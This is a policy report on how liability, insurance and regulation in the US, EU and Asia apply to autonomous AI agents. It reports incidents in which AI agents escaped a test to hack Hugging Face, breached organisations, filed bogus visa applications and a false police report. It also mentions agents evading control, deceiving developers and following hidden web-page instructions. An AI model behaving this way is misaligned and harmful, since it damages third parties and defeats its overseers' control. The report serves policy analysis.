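| Model | A hosted service | An open-weight model |
| Computing | A rented server | The builder's own machine |
| Accounts | Email, messaging and code-sharing sites | Few, if a site requires a real identity |
| Payment | A person's bank card | Cryptocurrency, where sellers accept it |

Companies that host models have considerable influence over the agents that use them. Anthropic, for example, stopped people from using their Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, a free harness. Users could still pay for other hosted models, though the tokens could be expensive, or run a model at home. Mac minis with plenty of memory became so popular that they sold out, but Xataka's writer found local models impractical for most people because of the price of hardware.

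Hobbyists can now build agents from parts that once came from a single supplier. A researcher quoted by IBM argued that OpenClaw challenges the idea that one company must control an agent's model, memory, tools and security for it to work well. Open-weight models have also made agents much cheaper to run. Krejsa and von Davier's *Agents of Change* cites a report that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, cost about a tenth as much to run as comparable OpenAI models. If the model accounts for $8 of an agent's $10 daily cost, a tenfold reduction in the model's cost would cut the total to $2.80, and an agent earning $12 a day could accumulate $100 in 11 days.

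Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best hosted ones. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they trailed by about three months on average, while the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months that December. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and open-weight models may be worse at unfamiliar work than at benchmarks. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every seven months, then with a three-month lag open-weight agents can complete tasks about three quarters as long as the best agents can, and with an eight-month lag a little under half as long.

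The largest open-weight models also need more memory than most home computers have. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models within about a year. A hobbyist who rents a server may therefore have a comparable agent some months after a leading company does, while one who runs it at home may have to wait about a year. If a company withholds a dangerous ability from its hosted model, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before people can run something similar that no provider can switch off.

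## Liability and insurance

Liability is the legal duty to pay for harm. A court can order someone to pay for the damage an agent causes, even when strangers have copied the agent and no court can recall it. The more of the harm a company expects to pay for, the more reason it has to keep human reviewers, test for longer or abandon a release.

### How much of the harm a company expects to pay for

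In the invented example of a payments agent, a $5 review prevents an average loss of $10. A deployer that bears 40% of the loss would spend $5 on the review to save itself only $4, so it drops the review, though society then loses $10 on average. It would keep the review only if it expected to bear more than half of the loss.

A company can expect to bear less than half even where the law makes it fully liable. Let d be the chance that the victim notices the harm and traces it to the company, w the chance that the victim then sues and wins, and r the part of the loss that the company actually pays after losing. The company's expected share is:

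d × w × r

If d is 0.8, w is 0.5 and r is 1, the share is 40%. If victims trace only a third of the harm, the share falls to 17%. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) notes that two of the three organisations that Claude models breached during Anthropic's tests hadn't detected the intrusion themselves. Victims who know about an attack may still not sue. For example, Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to take OpenAI to court over the July attack, according to the Cyprus Mail.

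The share of the harm that a company expects to pay for also affects whether it releases an agent. In an earlier example, a company was 95% sure that its agent was safe and would earn $100 million if it was right, but an unsafe agent would do $10 billion of harm. The company's expected earnings are $95 million and the expected harm is $500 million, so it would hold the agent back if it expected to pay for more than 19% of the harm. Under full liability, a company may hold back even an agent worth releasing, because it pays for all of the harm but shares the benefit with customers.

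An important difference between liability rules is whether a careful company has to pay. Under negligence rules, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American courts sometimes judge this by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would have prevented, so a deployer would probably be negligent if it skipped a $5 review that would have prevented an expected loss of $10. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution.

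Suppose each reviewed payment still causes an average of $8 of harm, through errors no reviewer could catch, and earns the deployer $6 of profit. Under negligence rules, the deployer owes nothing because it was careful, so it keeps the $6 and continues. Under strict liability, it must pay for the harm, so it loses $2 per payment and switches the agent off. Negligence rules therefore mostly affect how carefully a company runs an agent, while strict liability also affects whether it runs the agent at all.

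### Routes to a claim

| Route | What a claimant must usually show | Difficulty with an autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The company may argue that nobody could have foreseen the agent's action |
| Product liability | The product was defective, and the defect caused the harm | Courts may not treat the agent as a product, or its behaviour as a defect |
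| Agency law | Someone acted on the company's behalf | The law regards software as a tool, not as someone who acts |
| Computer-misuse law | A person deliberately entered a computer without permission | No person may have meant to |

Negligence is the most likely basis for a civil suit over a rogue agent, according to the Cyprus Mail. Such a suit is weakest on foreseeability, because developers train agents to find solutions that nobody specified. In its analysis of a California bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that courts might struggle to apply concepts like foreseeability and blame to systems that behave unpredictably. But each publicised incident makes the next one easier to foresee. After the July attack, a developer that connects a hacking-capable agent to the internet will find it harder to argue that it could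 not have foreseen an attack.

That bill, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. It prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute's wording, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 316*, still allows a developer to dispute causation or foreseeability, or to argue that someone else was partly at fault. In the hardest cases, arguing that no reasonable company would have expected the agent to do what it did may work almost as well as the barred defence.

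Product liability avoids some of this, because the claimant can focus on the product rather than on the company's conduct. American courts have only begun to accept that AI software is a product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). Product liability suits agents that a company has released, but it is a poor fit for an internal research model that escapes during a test, because the developer never sold that model.

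### Whose act it was

The term "AI agent" is misleading in law. A legal agent is a person or company that acts for another, called the principal, who is often responsible for what the agent does. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, as Dickinson Wright explains. A company therefore can't claim that its software exceeded its instructions the way an employee might. In 2024, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer, but a Canadian tribunal held the airline to what the chatbot had told a customer. In nearly every American state, an order that an AI agent places can bind the agent's owner even if no person reviewed it.

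Treating an AI agent as a tool works well for promises and purchases but less well when the agent injures a stranger, because owning a tool doesn't make someone liable for every accident with it. An employer must usually pay for wrongs that employees commit at work, even if the employer was careful, and some scholars want to extend this rule to AI agents. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, points out that the employer pays only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent can't commit one unless it has a legal duty to violate. LawAI therefore considers giving agents actual duties. The alternative is for courts to ask whether a person who did the same thing would have committed a wrong, but LawAI worries that this comparison could hide important differences between people and AI systems.

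*Artificial Intelligence and Interspecific Law* (2023), by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, argued instead for giving AI systems a legal form, as the law already does with businesses, so that claimants have a definite party to sue. This would help when nobody can tell which of several people directed an agent. But a claimant would recover little from a company that contains an agent and has no money. A legal identity for agents would protect victims only if the people and firms behind them had to fund or insure them.

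Somebody with money has to be answerable for what an AI agent does because the usual ways of controlling an unfaithful agent depend on the agent being human. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the law professor Noam Kolt, examines three of them: incentives, monitoring and enforcement. An employer can offer an employee a bonus, check the work, and dismiss or sue the employee over a betrayal. An AI agent doesn't need a salary. Its reasons may be impossible to interpret, and it may act too fast and in too many places for a person to follow. It also has no savings or liberty for a court to take away.

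Industry practice supports Kolt's point about monitoring. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that Chris Painter, METR's president, told senators in September that detailed human supervision is often impossible and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Developers can still shape an agent's behaviour through training, and they can switch off a hosted agent. The practical purpose of liability is to give developers and deployers a reason to use these methods.

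### When nobody intended a break-in

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American hacking law, lets a victim with at least $5,000 of losses sue, but most of its offences require intentional, unauthorised access to a computer. A developer whose agent breaks out of a test may not learn of the intrusion until days later. No court has decided how to assess intent when an AI system breaks into a computer without a person directing it. An appeals court ruled in August on Amazon's claim against Perplexity, but that case involved agents working for human users, the Cyprus Mail notes.

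Mondaq suggests that prosecutors could use a clause covering anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. On this theory, a company is reckless if it tells a capable model to exploit software, turns off the safeguards and leaves the model some connection to the internet. But the access must still be intentional, because recklessness in that clause applies only to the damage. Mondaq also cites Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university and military computers in 1988. A court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to do damage. However, Morris deliberately sent out a program designed to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI thought it had confined its agents to a test.

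A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's hacking law. OpenAI is contesting the suit and points to its published report on the attack and its decision to hold back a model. Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures that a third party has approved. Unlike a payment to a victim, such an order would directly restrain building as well as release. Dickinson Wright describes both cases as pending.

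On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill to close the gap in federal law. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* describes the main provisions of their AI Agent Accountability Act:

| Who | When the bill would apply | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, meaning whoever runs the agent | They knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss | Liability under the existing hacking law |
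| Developer | They knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack, and didn't take reasonable precautions | Criminal and civil liability |
| Either | They commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence | Federal and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them |

Under the bill, a developer's liability would depend on what it knew about the agent's abilities and what it did about them, which are easier to establish than whether anyone meant to break in. A developer that had just tested its model's hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about them, so the dispute would be over which precautions were reasonable. The provision for operators is harder to interpret. It could require a court to decide whether the agent behaved recklessly, which is an odd question to ask about software, or whether the person running it did. Hawley's earlier remark about users who deploy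 agents "in a reckless way", quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, supports the second reading.

The bill covers internal use, since a developer that tests its own agent is also its operator. But the "had reason to know" standard could discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, though less so if courts treated failure to test as unreasonable in itself. Records create a similar problem. Mondaq advises companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a written risk assessment can answer a charge of recklessness, but the same document can prove that the company knew about the danger.

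Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers, which should help Murphy more than Hawley. Grande (2026) reports in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* that a House Democrat has also drafted a bill to make suing AI developers easier. But President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation and could veto either bill.

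### Developers, deployers and users

Several parties may have contributed to the same accident. A developer trained the model, another company may have built a product around it, a business gave it passwords, and an employee set it a task, perhaps without telling anyone. Courts can divide the damages according to fault, which seems fair but can weaken each party's reason to take care. Suppose a $5 review would prevent a $10 loss, and the developer and the deployer each expect to bear 40% of that loss and the user 20%. No party would save more than $4, so none of them pays for the review, even though together they would lose $10 without it.

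The companies could solve this by contract. If the deployer can review payments most cheaply, it could accept the whole loss in return for a lower price, and it would then keep its reviewer. Terms that make customers responsible can be a way of avoiding safety costs, but they make sense for errors that the customer can prevent, such as giving an agent access to a bank account it doesn't need.

But some developers appear to go much further. According to Dickinson Wright, new terms from one of the largest providers, which it doesn't name, make business customers "solely responsible" if the provider's AI makes a mistake. A customer can't retrain the model to stop using passwords it finds online. If the customer bears the whole cost of that behaviour, the developer has less reason to correct it. A small customer may also be unable to pay for the damage.

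These terms don't bind outsiders. A hospital that never agreed to the developer's contract can still sue the developer if an agent damages the hospital's computers. The developer may then recover what it pays from its customer, if the customer promised to reimburse it. When a developer uses an agent internally, there is no customer to blame, so the responsible company is easier to identify once someone detects the harm.

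An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of September 2025, would limit such contracts. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, it would treat AI systems as products under federal law and void contract terms that unreasonably restrict a developer's liability. A deployer that wasn't independently at fault could be dismissed from the case if the court had jurisdiction over the developer and the developer could pay. Developers would therefore bear most of the cost, but a deployer that altered or misused the system without permission would remain liable.

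### The European rules from December 2026

People in Europe will soon find it easier to claim compensation from companies that release defective agents. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability, so the victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but need not prove that the company was careless. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) explains that software counts as a product even when it is supplied as a hosted service.

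Several provisions suit AI agents unusually well. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. A company can't avoid liability on the grounds that a defect arose after the sale if an update or a missing safety update caused it. Its liability also isn't reduced if a hacker exploited a weakness in the product, which matters for agents that follow instructions hidden in web pages. If an agent deletes someone's family photographs, the owner can claim compensation for the lost data.

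The foreseeability problem partly remains, because member states can generally still allow the "development risks" defence, under which a manufacturer escapes liability if scientific knowledge at the time wasn't advanced enough to reveal the defect. But Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a software manufacturer remains in control as long as it can supply updates. A developer that learns of dangerous behaviour in its hosted agent and leaves the agent running would therefore have trouble using this defence.

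Only individuals can claim under the directive, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it after the July attack. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a harness for nothing faces no claim under it, but a company that builds the same harness into a commercial product may. The exclusion is sensible if the aim is to protect volunteers, but it also means that strict liability doesn't apply to agents released this way, which are the hardest to withdraw.

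Member states must put the directive into national law, and many were slow to do so. Only Hungary had adopted its law by June 2026, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*, and Matheson reported on 4 December that Ireland hadn't yet published a draft. Until a state acts, a victim there usually can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Rules on claims based on carelessness will still differ between countries, because the European Commission withdrew its separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, as Micallef Grimaud (2026) recounts in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*. Britain may follow the EU in treating software and AI as products. Its Law Commission is consulting on this until 14 January 2027 and expects to report late that year.

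### Where liability fails

A defendant can't lose more than it owns. In the release example, a company with $1 billion would lose at most $1 billion, even if the release caused the possible $10 billion in harm. At a 5% risk, its expected cost is $50 million, less than the $95 million it expects to earn, so even a perfect legal system wouldn't deter it. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. A hobbyist with $20,000 in savings is judgment-proof at a much lower level of harm, as is a subsidiary whose parent company deliberately underfunds it.

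Someone who releases an agent anonymously may expect to pay nothing. In theory, a court can compensate for a low chance of detection by raising damages. If only one offender in ten is caught, the court can charge that one ten times the harm. But a hobbyist who couldn't pay for the harm itself can't pay the higher damages either. Many people may also have modified an open-weight model before it caused any damage. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that a panel of legal and technology experts in October saw this situation as one of the harder cases for existing law.

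States have legal immunity as well as secrecy. American law bars most suits against foreign governments. In 2017 a federal appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's suit alleging that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. He relied on an exception for wrongs that occur entirely in the United States, and the court held that part of this one had occurred abroad. A foreign state that sent an AI agent into an American's computer would have the same defence. The US government also keeps broad immunity for its armed forces' conduct in combat.

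The last problem is harm too large for any company to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, courts should add punitive damages for the risk the developer took. Suppose a flaw in an agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, which is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, and a 10% chance each year of causing a $50 million accident. To make the developer account for the full risk, a court would have to add $10 billion to the damages for the small accident.

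The great advantage of Weil's approach is that the developer pays while it still exists and the victims are still alive. But the court would need a credible estimate of the 0.1%, which nobody can observe directly. The award in this example is also 200 times the harm, and the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages of ten times the harm or more will rarely be constitutional. A legislature would probably have to create a new kind of penalty.

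### What insurers exclude and what they offer

Insurance turns an uncertain loss into a regular premium. An insurer that can see whether deployers review payments can charge less to those that do. But the discount can't exceed what the insurer expects to save, so insurance passes on the incentives that liability creates without correcting weak ones. If the deployer's legal share of the $10 loss is $4, the insurer will take at most $4 off the premium, and the $5 review still isn't worth buying.

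Insurance can help when the defendant is too poor to pay. Suppose the company with $1 billion had to insure against the full $10 billion before releasing its agent. An insurer that agreed there was a 5% chance of disaster would charge at least $500 million, far more than the company's expected earnings. The company would have to improve the agent or not release it.

Many insurers have been reducing their coverage of AI risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can add them to general liability policies, which cover injuries a business causes to other people. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drew up a much broader exclusion for some professional and directors' policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A business may therefore learn only after an accident that its ordinary policy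 doesn't cover an agent's mistakes.

Specialist firms have begun to sell cover for some of these risks. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays for certain losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up founded to insure agents, combines cover with an audit against its own safety standard. These policies suit a deployer whose agent gives customers wrong refunds, but they offer far less protection against an agent that damages thousands of companies at once.

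An insurer can handle many separate accidents more easily than one that hits many policyholders at once. Suppose it covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. Its expected payout is $100 million a year, and if the accidents are independent, a fund of $200 million would be enough in more than 99.8% of years. If all 1,000 deployers use the same model and fail together, the expected payout is still $100 million a year, but the insurer would owe $10 billion once a century on average.

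### The nuclear model

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large nuclear power plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute afterwards, up to about $160 million per reactor. Together these provide roughly $16 billion. The industry's liability ends there, and Congress decides what to do about any remaining harm.

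Cristian Trout adapted this system to AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would be strictly liable for events that caused, or could easily have caused, a catastrophe, and they would have to carry insurance. Their liability would be capped. It would also be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer rather than against every company that used the model. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and press for stricter regulation, because a single catastrophe could cost them so much. If developers also shared losses as reactor owners do, each would have a financial reason to object to a careless rival.

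The experts at the October panel discussed a Price-Anderson system for AI and noted that the risk would be hard to price, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses. Reactor designs, by contrast, stay in use for decades, and inspectors can visit the reactors. An insurer that knows little may also set its price too low. If several insurers bid to insure the same developer, the one that most underestimates the danger will tend to win, just as the most optimistic of many developers is the most likely to release an agent.

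AI also has too few large developers to share losses as widely as reactor owners do. The United States has more than 90 reactors, while five frontier developers would each have to contribute over $3 billion to a $16 billion fund. One accident might involve several of them and damage the finances of the rest.

The limit on liability is the most serious drawback. A developer that would pay at most $3 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $500 billion disaster than a $20 billion one. Insurers may not participate without a limit, but it leaves the public with the largest risks. Exclusive liability also gives deployers less reason to supervise their agents, because they can't owe anything for a catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would apply only to developers that a government can identify, which excludes anonymous programmers and foreign intelligence services.

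## Public regulation before and after release

A lawsuit usually begins after an agent has done harm, and the defendant may be unable to pay. A government can step in earlier by setting rules for how companies train, use and release agents. But it has to know who is building an agent and be able to tell whether the builder is following the rules.

### Where a government can act

| Point of action | Whom officials must identify | What could trigger a rule | How officials could check | Penalty |
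|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Whoever owns or rents the computers | Computing power used | Data-centre records | An order to stop the training run |
| Internal use | The developer | Dangerous abilities, or access to the internet | Inspectors and activity logs | Fines, or an order to suspend use |
| Release | Whoever sells the agent or publishes the model | Test results or number of users | Tests before launch | Refusal or withdrawal of permission |
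| Deployment | The business or person using the agent | The kind of decision, or what the agent may do without approval | Audits of permissions and logs | Fines, or loss of a professional licence |
| After an incident | The developer and the deployer | Harm or unauthorised access | Compulsory reports and subpoenas | Fines for silence, or withdrawal of a hosted agent |

Training is the easiest point at which to set a numerical threshold. Engineers estimate the number of operations needed to train a language model with a simple formula:

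C ≈ 6 × P × D

The number of operations needed to train a model is about six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the main threshold in European law (10^25) but about an eighth of California's (10^26). A developer can calculate this before training begins, so it can hardly claim to have crossed a threshold unknowingly.

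Computing power is a poor measure of autonomy. A harness such as OpenClaw requires no training, so a rule based on training may cover the company that made the model but miss whoever gave the model a bank account and told it to make money.

Officials could regulate what an agent is permitted to do. CSIS wants suppliers to American defence agencies to describe an agent's permissions before a sale, and would reserve the most demanding tests for agents that have high autonomy, tools and access to critical systems. A similar rule could work outside defence, since an inspector can read a list of permissions. But a user can change those permissions right after an inspection.

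### Europe

The EU's AI Act regulates models through their providers, roughly the companies that develop them and put them on the market. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

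The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy can therefore help bring a model under the stricter duties but doesn't trigger them automatically.

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

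So far the Commission seems to have used the mildest of these powers. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had, where these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, campaign groups and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go further if necessary, up to fines and removal from the market. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations.

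The Act is weaker on internal use. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One of its explanatory recitals also excludes models used only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and people's rights aren't affected. A developer whose research agent broke into a hospital's computers would have trouble meeting the condition on rights, but only after the harm had occurred.

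A separate part of the Act regulates uses it calls high-risk, such as hiring and lending. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026) explains that a company's duties under this part depend on what the system does and on whether the company develops or deploys it. The Act requires human oversight suited to a system's autonomy only when its use is already high-risk. From 2 December 2027, some deployers will also have to assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before using the system. An agent that rejects job applicants would fall under these rules, but one that starts online businesses might not.

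A newer European proposal does have rules triggered by autonomy. The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission presented on 11 November 2026, includes provisions on software that can make contracts for its user without human intervention. According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), consumers would choose on first use whether to confirm every contract, only some (such as those above a certain price) or none. If the agent's provider were paid for proposing a contract, it would have to disclose the payment and get the consumer's confirmation regardless of that choice.

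This proposal would protect the person who uses the agent. It would do little for anyone else the agent harmed, and a consumer could still give the agent wide freedom to buy by choosing not to confirm its purchases. The European Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a text, and the rules would not apply until a year after they enter into force.

British regulators are applying existing law to agents. According to Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026), Meta amended its consumer terms after launching its personal agent, Muse, in the UK and holding talks with the competition regulator. It also agreed to voluntary monitoring by the privacy regulator. The regulators expect companies to reassess a product when it changes, which suits agents well because an update that removes an approval step can matter more than the original launch.

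### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. They must also send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which few other laws require.

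California's definition of catastrophic risk covers some autonomous behavior by AI models. It includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. It also includes a model that evades its developer's or user's control. In either case, the risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. But a developer's duties depend on computing power and revenue, so a small company with a very autonomous agent has none of the main duties.

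Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test meant to provoke it. A developer could therefore argue that it had no duty to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which injured nobody.

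California's penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a company with $20 billion in turnover can save $5 million by skipping a required test and has an even chance of being caught. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation gives an expected cost of $500,000, so the company would save money by skipping the test. The maximum European fine would be $600 million, for an expected cost of $300 million. Bad publicity adds to both costs, but only the European fine would be large enough to deter the company by itself.

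New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature passed in 2025 came closer to regulating autonomy. Its list of safety incidents included a model autonomously doing something a user hadn't requested, if this showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

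Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to *United States*, Tam's summary of frontier AI law. Such audits would help address a weakness in California and New York, which rely heavily on what companies report. Connecticut's narrower law covers internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. None of the four states requires developers to get permission before releasing an agent.

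### China and Singapore

China limited the use of OpenClaw where the state had the most control. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that authorities had warned government agencies and state-run companies, including large banks, against installing it on office computers. A rule like this needs no threshold for computing power, because the state knows its own offices and can discipline their staff, but it doesn't stop a programmer from building an agent at home. Meanwhile, local officials in Shenzhen were proposing subsidies for companies that built on OpenClaw.

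China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, which can include agents. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Neither the measures' scope nor these requirements depend on how autonomous a system is. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so most internal use is exempt.

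Unusually, Singapore has an official framework specifically for agents, published in January 2026. It advises organisations to assess risk before deployment by considering what an agent can access, how freely it acts and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It then advises them to limit the agent's permissions, name the people responsible, and require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible payment. Autonomy is central to this advice, but the framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it faces a penalty only if it also breaks another law.

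### The White House Accord

The US federal government has no comparable law for frontier models. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary scheme for officials to examine these models before public release. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light regulatory approach.

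The companies agreed to four layers of control:

- They will monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models don't hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the controls.
- An independent committee of each company's board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

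The first commitment covers training as well as deployment, so it applies to the kind of internal accident that caused the July attack. However, the accord doesn't limit how autonomous an agent can be or penalize companies for breaking their promises. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify how to test, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. A company could therefore honestly report that it had passed its audit when another auditor would have failed it. The text does acknowledge that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

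On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Its first test came when Anthropic disclosed more incidents. The company's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, and one had sent Philadelphia police a false report of a killing.

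The force responded that telling victims and repairing the damage were "not optional". But the Polish broadcaster RMF24 noted in *Incydent z AI*, its account of the visa and police incidents, that the force's statement named no penalty for a company that reported late. Clayton told an interviewer that the government should be a "cop on the beat", but the force was still only considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Until Congress or an agency with legal authority makes reporting compulsory, a developer that stays silent mainly risks the president's anger, unless a state law or contract requires it to report.

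### Investigations into developers

American authorities have so far relied mostly on general laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company's models. Bonta argues that developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks both during testing and after release. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened its safeguards. The subpoena compels OpenAI to hand over information but doesn't mean investigators have found a violation.

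The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October. It wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and plans to question senior executives, according to a source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws that month. Consumer law could apply if a company told customers that its agents were safer than it knew them to be. Like product liability, it fits less well when the company never sold the agent.

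None of these inquiries appears to have published findings by early December. They can still change behaviour, because executives may have to explain under oath why they removed a safeguard. But they are slow compared with an agent, and each one starts from an incident already known to investigators.

Congress may investigate more actively once Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. Lau and colleagues report that incoming committee leaders have promised oversight of AI companies, which is expected to cover how the companies disclose incidents. Some of these leaders oppose a special House panel on AI because it would take work from their own committees. House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus to quickly assess the causes of incidents, though a caucus can't issue subpoenas.

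### Whom the rules reach

| Builder | Main rules that apply | Main exemptions | Out of reach in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | EU duties for general-purpose models, and state frontier laws | Some purely internal use in the EU | Internal incidents that the company neither notices nor reports |
| Small company | Consumer and privacy law, and EU rules on high-risk uses | California's main duties, if revenue is $500 million or less | A firm that closes before an inquiry ends |
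| Open-source project | EU duties if its model has systemic risk or its system has a high-risk use | Some EU documentation duties, and duties based on training if it publishes only a harness | Copies that others have downloaded |
| Armed force | Its own government's military rules | The AI Act, for exclusively military use | Secret programmes and foreign forces |
| Anonymous group | The same laws as other small builders | The same exemptions as other small builders | The whole group, until someone identifies it |

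Focusing regulation on the large companies makes sense because they have the most capable models. But such rules may miss a more autonomous harness that a small company or volunteer project builds around one of those models.

### Whether rules would do more good than harm

Opponents of compulsory rules worry about delay. Suppose a safe agent would be worth $400 million a year to society and a government review delays its release by three months, at a cost of $100 million. If the agent could cause a $10 billion accident, the review is worth that cost only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than one percentage point. A review that mostly collects paperwork may not lower it that much. Trump has rejected what he calls "overly burdensome regulation", and Clayton also wants the government to stay informed without holding developers back.

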